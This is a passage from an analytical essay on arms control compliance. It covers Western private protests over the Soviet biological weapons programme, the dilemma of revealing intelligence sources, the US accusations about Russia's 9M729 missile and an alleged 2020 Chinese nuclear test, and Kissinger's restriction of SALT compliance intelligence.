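Some Soviet officials had already tried to be a little more open. Documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that in early January the Foreign Ministry circulated a proposal to exchange some information about biological weapons with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet claim never to have had such weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Foreign pressure might have helped the more open officials, but they had little influence.

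On 14 May Matlock and the British ambassador, Sir Rodric Braithwaite, delivered a joint démarche. They told Soviet diplomats that their governments had information about a large, secret biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg's slides, the two governments added that they wanted no public discussion and proposed, "Let's settle quietly." He gives no source for the quotation, but it fits what both governments then did.

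The protest reached the Soviet leadership within a day. On 15 May, at Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov sent him a letter about the programme. Zaikov was the member of the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee) who oversaw military industry. He admitted that by 1985 the military had developed twelve biological weapons "recipes" and the means to use them, but he also gave a slanted account of the programme's history and claimed that the Americans had a programme too.

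It is uncertain how much of this was news to Gorbachev. Hoffman thinks his role before that date is unclear. Leitenberg points out that the Politburo had been discussing the programme since November 1986, when it considered destroying the weapons stockpile while keeping everything else. The démarche at least made Gorbachev ask for a written account, and after 15 May he could not plausibly say he had not been told.

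Biopreparat and the military-industrial officials who supervised it then drafted the response to the démarche. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager who later defected himself, took the draft to Karpov. According to Leitenberg's slides, Karpov said he knew "that none of what is written here is true". Because the complaint was secret, Soviet leaders could let the people it accused write the reply.

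The Western governments kept raising the matter privately. On 17 May the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a short paper on the programme in a limousine, with only interpreters listening. Shevardnadze said he didn't think the paper's claims could be true, but would check.

Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, but he may not have pressed very hard. Leitenberg says that Bush kept telling Gorbachev he wasn't sure, though he bases this on Soviet documents and Gorbachev's book and has doubts about both. In public Bush was cheerful. He joked to reporters that the only thing that had gone wrong that day was Gorbachev throwing a perfect horseshoe on his first attempt, according to an exchange published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library.

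Six days later Thatcher told Gorbachev that she had information about Soviet work on biological weapons and that it caused "grave concern", according to slides from a talk by Hoffman at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). They had many other subjects to discuss. The catalogue entry for the conversation in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union* (2016) lists fifteen topics, including a royal visit and the British ambassador's residence. She also promised Gorbachev her "full support both privately and publicly", and her private secretary found him good-humoured throughout. This approach protected a reformer very well but put only mild pressure on him, because he could see that he had not lost her support by denying the programme.

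Baker sent another paper in July, and a group of officials met twice in Zaikov's office that month to prepare Shevardnadze's answer. After two months of protests, they could have reconsidered, but they chose to continue the cover-up. Shevardnadze's talking points for his meeting with Baker on 1 August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to an "unpleasant story" that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, and added that lying was always unproductive.

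A long negotiation followed, and in January 1991 American and British experts visited Soviet biological facilities for the first time. The private protests secured this access, since the convention gave nobody a right to inspect. But the Soviets continued their deception, lying to the experts about what they were seeing, and the experts left more suspicious than they had arrived. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior Americans and Britons pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme, "with no success".

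### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral agreement

The next real concession came after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, when Washington pressed Yeltsin, now president of Russia, to admit publicly that the programme had existed. He did so, and in April 1992 he banned it by decree. Yeltsin had no personal stake in the old denials, and he could blame his predecessors. The protests of 1990 may have helped, but the change of regime probably mattered more.

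Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme, but never did. In August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and his American counterpart, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister. In the letter, which Urban obtained, they said they were very concerned that parts of the programme were continuing "covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". They mentioned work towards industrial production of a plague strain resistant to sixteen antibiotics.

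Private pressure appeared to have succeeded a few weeks later, when the three governments signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Russia acknowledged that the violation had continued until March 1992 and promised access to the Defence Ministry's biological sites.

Some visits took place between 1992 and 1994, but the Russians then stalled. They insisted on settling definitions and procedures before anyone could enter a military site. They also demanded access to American military laboratories overseas, citing the principle that each side could inspect the other. The talks ended in 1996. American auditors reported in April 2000 that Russia had generally opened the civilian institutes that received American aid but had "consistently rebuffed" attempts to inspect the military ones, according to the Acronym Institute. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were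 still closed.

Using reciprocal visits to spare a violator embarrassment can also help it deflect suspicion. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who helped debrief Pasechnik, blames the State Department for accepting the principle of reciprocity at the first meeting with Soviet negotiators in London in 1990. In his testimony to Congress, *The Elephant in the Room* (2014), Davis argued that reciprocity made no sense when only one side had a weapons programme. The arrangement let Moscow open its laboratories without appearing to be the accused, but it also let Russian negotiators ask for visits they knew the Americans would refuse, and then suggest that the Americans were the ones with something to hide.

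Davis thinks the apparent success did further damage. London and Washington had applauded Yeltsin's decree and the trilateral agreement, and most of the world assumed the problem was over. As relations with Russia improved, it became harder each year to say that the problem remained.

### Why London and Washington kept quiet

There is less evidence about official motives than about what happened. Leitenberg says that the two governments did not want to weaken Gorbachev further, and later felt the same about Yeltsin. That is plausible, but his slides cite no document for it. Downing Street's file on relations with Moscow for April and May 1990, the weeks around the démarche, is still closed, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation says it is due for review in 2027.

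The Hurd–Eagleburger letter is better evidence for the Yeltsin period. Hurd and Eagleburger suggested that the work was going on without Yeltsin's knowledge, which gave him a way to stop it without admitting to a lie. They may also simply have believed it. Yeltsin complained that his deputies could not find out what was happening, and a Russian deputy foreign minister told Urban much the same about Biopreparat. Leitenberg, however, thinks Yeltsin was either never serious or wholly incompetent.

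Douglas Hogg, a British minister, told Urban in 1993 that beyond political pressure the West's options were "limited", and that a Russian government that ignored Yeltsin's policies would be a serious problem. This is a reasonable argument for protecting a reformer who controls the programme or might come to control it, but nobody could be sure that either president did. Protecting the defector and other sources may also have mattered, as may both governments' wish to finish their treaties with Moscow.

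### Whether publicity could have done better

The best argument for publicity is that secrecy suited the people who ran the programme. Leitenberg names only four men who knew everything about it, including Gorbachev, and says the KGB controlled the information that reached Gorbachev. A public charge backed by Pasechnik's testimony would have brought Soviet journalists, scientists and legislators into the dispute. It might also have strengthened the diplomats who lost the argument in January 1990. Those who wrote the denials would at least have had to defend them to a wider audience.

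Events after 1992 are a reason not to expect too much from public accusation. By then Russia had admitted the violation and Pasechnik had described his work in the British press, but the military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. In 1990, an open accusation might also have made Gorbachev more dependent on the army and the KGB, or given hard-liners another grievance to use against him. He was leaning on the army and the KGB by the end of that year, and hard-liners tried to overthrow him in August 1991.

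The prospect of inspection seems to have influenced Soviet officials more than accusations did. According to Leitenberg, the Politburo took up the question in 1986 because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors. It set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons, and after several delays the military destroyed much of both between 1989 and 1991. Advanced research continued, so this was at best partial compliance, and officials may have mainly wanted to remove evidence. But they made the decision more than three years before the first joint protest.

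Starting in private was reasonable in May 1990 because Germany's future was unsettled, Gorbachev might have responded, and a public charge would still have been available later. The case for staying private was much weaker by early 1991. Germany had united inside NATO the previous October, Shevardnadze had answered the protests with a flat denial, and the January visits had deepened the experts' suspicions. Fear for Gorbachev's survival was still a serious reason to keep quiet. But more private protests were unlikely to succeed unless Soviet leaders had reason to think the next one would be public.

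## The view that the evidence cannot be shown without losing its source

A public accusation helps only if others believe it, but showing the proof could expose its source, which may be a satellite, an intercepted telephone call or an official who still works for the accused government. Pasechnik was unusual because he had already reached Britain when London and Washington began to protest. Most informants are still in place, and intelligence agencies hope to keep using the same sensors for years. Officials who withhold evidence for this reason say they are protecting sources and methods, meaning the people, sensors and techniques that supply their intelligence.

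### How disclosure destroys a source

The accused state can work out from published evidence how its accuser obtained it. A photograph shows where the camera was and how much detail it can pick up, and a remark from a private meeting narrows the suspects to the people in the room. The accused state can then cut off the source. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by Carnegie and Carson, describes how this happens with each kind of intelligence. A state that learns others are listening to its calls switches to other channels. If it sees a satellite picture of its hidden site, it moves or covers the site. An informant may be expelled, imprisoned or killed.

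If a government publishes pictures of one country's secret nuclear plant, other countries it has not yet caught may move their own plants underground. Publication can also lead the violator to destroy evidence. Carnegie and Carson recount that during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who were then able to destroy mass graves and scatter the remains.

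During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won him support at home and helped to unite other governments against Moscow. But according to a CIA memorandum of March 1963, American intelligence had revealed so much about its workings that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Later that month the director of the CIA sent out a damage assessment, which concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. These officials were writing for colleagues, so they probably meant what they wrote, although people who work in secret may overestimate the harm publicity does.

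Disclosure can also do little harm to intelligence gathering. The accused state may lack the money to move its programme underground, or may already know about the satellite. Sometimes a leak or a new technology is about to expose the method anyway. Carnegie and Carson therefore define a "disclosure dilemma" narrowly, as one in which a government expects both some gain from exposing the violation (an "incrimination benefit") and some harm from the way others will adapt (an "adaptation cost"). A government that doesn't want to expose its partner has no dilemma, however valuable its source is. If it says it must protect sources and methods, it may be telling the truth about the risk without giving its real reason for keeping quiet.

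### Why a vague charge fails to persuade

Governments can compromise by making the accusation and withholding the evidence, but the details that would expose the source are often the ones that would convince people. Governments have reasons to lie about their rivals, so outsiders discount charges they cannot check. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* argued that the department's 2020 report offered little evidence, at a time when Washington was itself leaving arms control agreements.

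The accused state can deny everything and demand proof. It loses nothing by asking, and it learns more from any answer about how others are watching. Meanwhile, independent experts try to work out what the accuser has seen and may settle on the wrong weapon or a harmless explanation.

### Giving the secret to an international agency

A government can sometimes avoid choosing between silence and publicity by giving its evidence to an international body that will keep it secret and announce only its own conclusions. Inspectors who follow up a secret tip may also find something at the site that they can describe openly.

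In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested this idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), using new data on the intelligence governments had given the agency and an analysis of all cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

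The increase in sharing fits the view that fear for sources had been holding governments back. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to the agency's secrecy, because states also strengthened the IAEA's inspection powers after the 1991 Gulf War, and South Africa gave up its weapons at about the same time for its own reasons. The count also leaves out any facilities that nobody suspects.

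The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia is a second example. The United States had helped create and fund the tribunal, but refused to hand over intelligence that linked senior leaders to atrocities. The tribunal then adopted rules to protect confidential evidence, and American officials began to share more, which helped prosecutors indict the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević. The rules probably made a difference, but the United States and Britain promised their evidence on senior Yugoslavs in April 1999, when NATO was bombing the country and they had a strong motive to see Milošević indicted.

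Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that this solution has drawbacks. An agency that relies on secret evidence is less open to the public and to its own members, and the accused state may be unable to answer evidence it cannot see. The government that supplies the intelligence also gains influence because, as Carnegie and Carson put it, states can turn the "spigot" of information on and off, and so shape whom the agency investigates. An agency that depends on one main supplier could be strict with that country's enemies and know very little about its friends, even if its staff were impartial.

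Carnegie and Carson's work shows how hard it is to isolate concern for sources as a motive. They use American silence about Pakistan in 1978 to introduce the disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*, but in their earlier study of thirteen nuclear programmes they counted silence about Pakistan as a way to prevent other states from reacting. Both motives may have been at work, but if so, the case can't be strong evidence for either.

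Many arms control agreements have no neutral body that can receive secret evidence. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission consisted of the treaty's own parties, so any evidence Washington presented there would have gone straight to Moscow.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The US government released what it knew about the Russian missile over seven years, to a widening audience. The dates come mainly from the Congressional Research Service, which relies on press reports for some of the earlier ones.

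| Date | Audience | What the United States disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Congress | Concern about the tests |
| May 2013 | Moscow | The same concern, in private |
| January 2014 | NATO allies | The same concern |
| July 2014 | The public | A finding of violation, with the missile unnamed |
| April 2017 | The public | A list of the kinds of evidence already given to Russia |
| Late 2017 | The public | The missile's name |
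| November 2018 | The public | How Russia had combined two kinds of test |

The vague charge of 2014 failed in predictable ways. Russia's foreign ministry replied that "absolutely no proof has been provided", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Breaches INF Treaty, U.S. Says*. Many outsiders guessed that the charge concerned the R-500, a different cruise missile, until American officials ruled it out. Reif (2015), in *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*, reports that the analyst Pavel Podvig suspected only a technical breach, in which Russia had tested a legal naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher. A year after the finding, a respected specialist could still reasonably think the violation was minor.

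Slow analysis explains much of the delay before late 2011. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official who first raised the issue with Moscow, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known about a new cruise missile in 2008 but learned only later in the test series that Russia would launch it from the ground. She was defending her own administration's record, but Coats gave a similar account three years later under the next administration.

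The missile's range was also hard to prove. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly before running out of fuel, but cruise missiles can turn in flight and may not fly their full range in a test. Analysts watching a single test would probably lack the data to estimate the maximum, and would also need to estimate the missile's weight and fuel. This difficulty strengthens the argument for secrecy, because a convincing public proof might have shown Russia how accurately American sensors could measure its tests.

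By the end of 2011 the administration had concluded that the tests raised a compliance concern, so the need for analysis explains less of the delay that followed. The administration waited more than a year to confront Moscow and another fourteen months to tell the public. Protecting a source may be a reason not to publish evidence, but it is a weaker reason not to complain in private, and no reason to delay announcing a finding that reveals no evidence. A better explanation for the second delay is that officials hoped to save the treaty by bringing Russia back into compliance. Gottemoeller said in August 2014 that the United States was "wholly committed to the continued viability" of the treaty. By then Russia's support for separatists in Ukraine had damaged relations so badly that a public accusation could do less further harm.

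Senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte suspected another political motive. In February 2014 they asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that needed the Senate's approval and received it in December 2010. That motive could explain the silence before the vote, when analysts may still have been unsure what they were looking at, but it cannot explain the silence in the years afterwards.

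Alliance management is a weaker explanation. A public accusation was bound to raise the question of whether NATO needed new missiles of its own, and nearly three million people had protested across Europe in October 1983 against the last ones. Washington had reason to prepare its allies, and it briefed them in January 2014, six months before it told the public. But if officials had mainly been worried about the allies, they would probably have briefed them earlier.

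Concern for sources best explains why the 2014 finding gave no details, but it does not explain why Washington kept the missile's name from the public until late 2017. By April 2017, American officials had told Russia the internal designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. These facts would have helped Russian investigators trace a leak far more than a published name would. It is unclear when Washington shared them, and Russia complained in September 2014 that it had received no details, so the secrecy may have made more sense at first.

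Naming the 9M729 missile led Russia to acknowledge that it existed, and the argument moved to how far it could fly. The Russians said that its longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit. In January 2019 they showed foreign military attachés the missile's canister, but American officials stayed away, arguing that a canister on display proved nothing about range. The United States still had not published the data behind its own estimate of the range.

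The later disclosures also followed changes in policy. Washington released the name around the time it announced new measures against Russia, and Coats described the tests about six weeks after President Trump said the United States would leave the treaty.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

The United States also gave no evidence at first when it accused China in February 2026. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and prepared for some with yields in the hundreds of tons. He gave a date for only one, 22 June 2020. He said that China had hidden its activities by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity. Much of the energy then compresses the gas in the cavity, so less shakes the surrounding rock.

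On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave some details, which the Hudson Institute published in the transcript *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). He said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near China's Lop Nur test site at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, but that nobody could calculate the yield from the reading alone, because the calculation depended on how well the cavity had muffled the blast. When a reporter asked whether the conclusion rested more on circumstantial evidence than on intelligence, he declined to add anything.

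Independent monitors were more cautious. On 6 February the test ban treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), stated that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. Beijing's ambassador in Vienna soon cited this statement to rebut the charge (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). But the CTBTO could not rule out a test too small for its network to identify. After Yeaw gave the exact time, it reported the two tiny events mentioned earlier and said that it could not determine their cause with confidence. On-site inspections might settle the question, but the treaty provides for them only once it is in force.

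Ben Dando of the Norwegian foundation NORSAR found that the pattern of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and Liang reports that NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can produce similar patterns. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of one part of the site from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, which neither supported nor disproved the charge. No other government had confirmed the American claim by 17 February 2026, when PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* appeared.

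SWP, a German research institute, later took the charge more seriously. According to its *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), the State Department estimated the yield at 10 tons if the explosion was not decoupled. Decoupling can shrink the apparent yield by a factor of at least 20 to 40, so the real yield could have been 200 to 400 tons, which would be too large for the non-nuclear explosions that weapons laboratories are allowed to conduct. The arithmetic is correct, but the higher range assumes that China used decoupling, which is part of what Washington has to prove. At 10 tons, the argument from size is much weaker.

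SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the blast. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events nearly 60 kilometres apart, which would rule this out if they were exact, but locations for such weak signals are rough. SWP places the events beneath the test site, while the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts them more than 100 kilometres away from it.

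The public evidence therefore does not settle the matter, and the American case depends on intelligence that Washington has not released. Christopher Ford, who held DiNanno's post in the first Trump administration, thinks that intelligence exists. In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, Ford (2026) points out that American officials could not have learned from a seismometer what yields China was preparing to test, and he finds the charge "highly credible". Ford has relevant experience, but he once supervised DiNanno and has long wanted the United States to conduct small tests of its own.

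Ford also gives some support to the view that protecting sources caused the delay. The State Department's June 2020 compliance report expressed concern about activity at Lop Nur, and he says its few sentences on China were all that officials "had permission to say". A classified annex contained more. Because officials had drafted the report before 22 June, it shows only that they were already withholding intelligence about Lop Nur. According to KRDO, a former senior official told CNN that the government had since declassified information about the 2020 test. This suggests that at least part of the delay came from secrecy rather than slow analysis.

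Concern for sources cannot explain why the US government kept quiet about the seismic reading. The Makanchi station belongs to the test ban treaty's international network, so its existence was public, and the CTBTO had the same data. Officials may have thought the reading too weak to publish without the intelligence needed to interpret it, but in 2026 they published it without that intelligence.

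Analysts may also have become more certain over time. Rodgers and Bermudez note that American scientists experimented with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 to learn how to recognise hidden low-yield tests. The results might have helped analysts interpret older data from Lop Nur. This is speculation, but it would explain why DiNanno was much more definite than earlier compliance reports.

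A simpler explanation for the timing is political. DiNanno raised the charge of Chinese testing immediately after discussing President Trump's order to resume testing, which the charge helped to justify. With New START gone, the administration also wanted China to join talks on a replacement. SWP accepts that Washington may have had good reasons to protect its sources, but does not think the timing was a coincidence. The political motive better explains why officials spoke in 2026 than why they had said nothing since 2020, and it does not show that the charge is false.

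### Telling a source concern from a pretext

The claim that publishing evidence would endanger its source is most credible when publication would tell the accused state something it does not already know. Officials who have given Moscow the coordinates of its missile tests cannot easily argue that telling their own citizens the missile's name would endanger a source. They might still worry about what other countries would learn, but then they should be able to say what that is.

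A government that wants to stop a violation and fears only for its source will normally still use the evidence in private. It will brief legislators with security clearances, warn close allies, pass what it can to an international agency and press the violator without revealing how it knows. Washington eventually did most of this over the 9M729, which suggests that it wanted Russia to stop. In the Chinese case, Yeaw said that Beijing and Moscow had received cables about the allegations. When a reporter asked whether Washington had sent them before or after New START expired, he did not say.

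Secrecy that ends just when policy changes deserves suspicion, but the timing does not prove that the government's concern for its source was false. A government that has decided to leave a treaty has more to gain from convincing others, while the risk to its source may be the same as before. It could honestly decide to accept the loss of a source it had previously wanted to protect. But that means it had been weighing the source against its policy all along, so it can no longer claim that protecting the source left it no choice.

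Internal records can show who asked for secrecy. If intelligence officers objected to publication and named the sensor or informant they expected to lose, the concern was probably real. If they were willing to release the evidence and the objection came from officials who managed relations with the accused state, protecting sources was probably a pretext.

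## The view that leaders hide violations to protect their own policies

Released records show that the requests for secrecy about the 1972 SALT agreements came from the staff of Henry Kissinger, their chief architect. Critics accused him of restricting intelligence to hide Soviet cheating and protect his own work. They also claimed that the restrictions kept the United States from responding. The evidence is strong that Kissinger restricted the intelligence, weak that the Soviet Union committed serious violations, and mixed on whether the restrictions delayed a response.

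### What a leader stands to lose

A leader who signs a treaty vouches that the other side will comply. If it cheats, his opponents can say he was fooled, even when the cheating does little military damage. This gives him a reason to hide the evidence, and he can do so because his own officials decide who sees it.

The motive is strongest when a decision is near. Evidence of cheating can lose a leader votes for ratification, give an election challenger an issue to campaign on, or make legislators unwilling to approve a follow-on treaty with the same partner. President Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974 and agreed on the outline of a second SALT treaty, according to the White House's *Joint US-Soviet Communiqué* (1974). Two weeks later, Kissinger warned Congress that a divisive debate about the deal would make Moscow doubt the future of détente, the policy of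 easing tension between the two countries, as NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought* reported.

Leaders may still have a motive to hide violations after a treaty is ratified. At the 1979 hearing of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, Senator John Glenn predicted that after putting so much into the campaign to sell SALT II, officials would blur the evidence of any early violation before it reached the president. Sidney Graybeal, the former American commissioner, disagreed. He said that people who believe in arms control want to settle compliance questions early, because unresolved questions will undermine the agreement. His reasoning makes sense for a leader who expects the violation to come out anyway, but a leader who thinks he can get the next treaty signed first has more reason to wait.

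Critics of a treaty have political motives too. Senator Henry Jackson, who led the criticism of Soviet compliance, ran for president in 1976. That February his aide Richard Perle had lunch with Jack Marsh, an adviser to President Ford. According to Marsh's note, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Strategic Arms Limitation* file, Perle told him that the next SALT agreement would be an issue in the primaries and the general election, and cited a Jackson poll in Massachusetts in which 48 per cent were dissatisfied with détente. Officials who feared that Jackson would use compliance intelligence against them were probably right, but that did not entitle them to keep it from him.

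### The disputed Soviet acts

The most serious dispute concerned a new Soviet missile, the SS-19. The Interim Agreement barred each side from converting launchers for "light" intercontinental missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but it did not define a heavy missile. The Americans had wanted a definition but the Soviets had refused, so on the last day of the talks the American delegation announced that it would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviets made clear they did not agree.

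The Soviets then began replacing the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had about 100, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). Throw-weight, roughly the payload a missile can carry, increased even more, from 1,800 pounds to 7,000, according to Defense Secretary James Schlesinger.

The two sides had agreed that the dimensions of silos could grow by no more than 15 per cent. Even that limit was ambiguous, because a silo's volume grows by 15 per cent if only its depth increases by 15 per cent, by 32 per cent if only its diameter does, and by 52 per cent if both do. The Soviets dug some silos deeper and used the space inside them better. In doing so they ignored an American warning but did not break any promise they had made.

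Another dispute concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile. The ABM Treaty banned both sides from testing air-defence radars against long-range ballistic missiles, because such tests might turn an air-defence network into a missile defence. In 1973 American intelligence began picking up a signal like the SA-5 radar's during Soviet missile tests. The Soviets said they were using the radar only to take measurements on the test range. The United States had said in 1972 that it would not object to such use.

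American officials thought the Soviets had clearly broken the rules in one case. The Soviets could put missiles on new submarines if they dismantled older launchers within four months, and in early 1976 they were late in dismantling 41 of them. Graybeal called this the only clear violation he knew of. The delay breached the legally binding dismantling procedures but not the limit on launchers. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators he had no evidence that the Soviets ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed.

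The State Department sent the Senate an account of SALT compliance in February 1978 and updated it in July 1979. The account covers all eight American complaints. The table is based on the 1979 version, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed with its hearing, and adds dates from the Defense Department paper attached to Connor's memorandum.

| Soviet conduct | Washington noticed | Washington complained | Outcome |
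|---|---|---|---|
| Extra silos | Early 1973 | June 1973 | Washington accepted that they were launch-control facilities |
| SS-19 missile | First test, April 1973 | Early 1975 | SALT II negotiators agreed on a definition of "heavy" |
| SA-5 radar | 1973 | February 1975 | The activity stopped |
| Growing concealment of weapons programmes | 1974 | Early 1975 | The growth stopped |
| Inaccurate report on dismantled missile-defence test launchers | After July 1974 | No date given | Washington asked for more care in future |
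| New radar on the Kamchatka peninsula | October 1975 | December 1975 | Moscow confirmed that the site was a test range |
| Late dismantling of old launchers | Early 1976 | Moscow admitted it first | Moscow caught up |
| Net over a test silo | Early 1977 | No date given | Moscow removed the net |

The Carter administration was negotiating SALT II when it published this account, so it had an interest in making the record look good. The Heritage Foundation distrusted the account for that reason but still thought it implausible that the Soviets would have risked putting illegal missiles in the extra silos.

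Better evidence comes from the minutes of a private meeting on 5 March 1975, where Ford and his advisers went through the main disputes (National Security Council, 1975). Kissinger said the SS-19 was legal. Schlesinger, who often disagreed with him over SALT, said the Soviets had violated the American statement but not the treaty, and that such statements "make you feel good, but not much else." William Colby, then head of the CIA, called the SA-5 tests the closest thing to a technical violation. His colleague Carl Duckett said the agency had always believed the extra silos were for launch control. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the sites had tunnels, underground buildings and extensive electronics, which would have been a very expensive disguise.

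The meeting was partly about what to tell Jackson's subcommittee, and Ford was pleased that Schlesinger could describe the disputes as ambiguities. But the advisers told each other much the same thing they planned to tell Congress. By March 1975, at least, the government was not hiding a violation it believed had happened.

Officials sometimes chose gentler words as SALT II approached. In its January 1976 paper, the Defense Department said that the SA-5 tests, if not a violation, could be called a "circumvention" of the treaty. In its 1979 account, the State Department called them ambiguous. The change may only reflect the two departments' different habits, but it was convenient for an administration seeking votes for a new treaty.

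### How the holds worked

The evidence that Kissinger restricted the intelligence comes mainly from the House Select Committee on Intelligence, led by Otis Pike, a Democratic congressman from New York. In January 1976 the House voted to block publication of the committee's report until the White House had censored it. *The Village Voice* printed most of a leaked copy the next month, and the full text appeared in 1992 as *The Unexpurgated Pike Report*.

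When the CIA put a report on "hold", it showed it only to named people and left it out of its regular publications. The committee found twelve reports on SALT compliance that had been held for between one day and more than six months. Kissinger's staff controlled who saw them. Officials had used holds before, including in the Cuban missile crisis, but the committee thought no other use carried a greater risk of corrupting intelligence. It objected that Kissinger, who had sponsored the agreements, also controlled the evidence on whether they were working.

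On 17 October 1972 a colonel on Kissinger's staff telephoned the CIA. According to the agency's note, he said Kissinger "wanted to avoid any written judgment" that the Soviets had violated the agreements. He said that if the CIA's director thought they had, he should write to Kissinger privately, and the National Security Council would decide. In normal American practice, policy officials decided whether there had been a violation. Discouraging the agency from giving its opinion in ordinary reports went further, because it left other departments and Congress with less information. Nixon was three weeks from re-election, though the quoted note doesn't mention that.

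The CIA's leaders went along with the restrictions. Notes from the following week, attached to a White House memorandum by Marsh and Hyland (1975), record that Edward Proctor, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, told officials from other agencies to hold a draft report until Kissinger had replied. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, objected that he had to keep Secretary of State William Rogers informed, and asked the CIA to alert him when it was holding something back. The next day the CIA's director told Proctor not to respond to that request.

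The most revealing hold concerned the extra silos, though its history has to be pieced together from several documents. The committee lists an item held from 19 June to 8 August 1973, and according to a CIA letter attached to the Marsh and Hyland memorandum, the agency published a held report on special Soviet silos on 8 August. In late June, while the report was on hold, Nixon raised the silos with Brezhnev. On 13 July Proctor noted that nobody had briefed Rogers. U. Alexis Johnson, who led the American SALT delegation, and Graybeal, who was responsible for raising compliance questions with Moscow, had not been told either. Cline's colleagues at the State Department hoped Rogers would ask Kissinger for permission to tell Johnson and Graybeal.

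The Soviet leader knew about the American complaint before the US Secretary of State had been briefed on the intelligence behind it. Fear of leaks explains the delay in briefing the Secretary better than the need to protect a source from Moscow. It was one of the two main reasons officials gave the committee, along with needing time to understand complicated evidence. But the leaks they feared came from officials trying to influence SALT policy, so preventing leaks also meant keeping evidence from people who might oppose that policy.

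Johnson had a similar surprise the same summer, when he learned from the Soviets of an agreed interpretation from July 1972 that nobody on his delegation remembered. On 7 June he cabled the White House to ask for the text.

The committee also gives dates for five items held in 1974. They went on hold between 29 June and 22 October, and all five came off hold on 17 December. A separate list in the report differs slightly. The longest of these holds lasted about five and a half months, so the figure of more than six months must be a mistake or come from an item whose dates the committee did not print.

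The holds therefore covered the months before the Vladivostok meeting and ended about three weeks after it. That timing fits the view that Kissinger wanted to avoid disputes over compliance while he negotiated the next treaty. A CIA list of SALT items awaiting his action is dated 1 November, so he had a chance to act on them before the meeting. But by late 1974 stories about Soviet violations were appearing in the press, which made secrecy less useful, and Washington was about to raise several complaints in Geneva. Either the press stories or the planned complaints could explain the release in December.

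The Defense Department's paper gives some direct evidence of motive. Its reasons for the early reluctance to circulate the facts include the danger to sources, the gravity of an accusation, and the risk of disclosing information about "on-going negotiations". The government therefore cited the follow-on talks as one reason for secrecy, though this may have meant only that officials did not want to reveal their bargaining positions.

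### Kissinger's replies

Kissinger answered the charges at a press conference on 9 December 1975. According to the National Security Archive, he was still Secretary of State but had by then lost his post as national security adviser. He said that the Verification Panel of senior officials had considered every issue, and that all its members had received the intelligence immediately. He also said that nobody had objected to how the government handled it, and that no hold had lasted more than two months.

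The documents contradict most of this. Held reports normally went only to Kissinger, the defense secretary and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which left out several members of the panel. Proctor complained in writing in July 1973 that a long hold would make people suspect that important information was being withheld. Three of the five dated holds from 1974 lasted more than three months.

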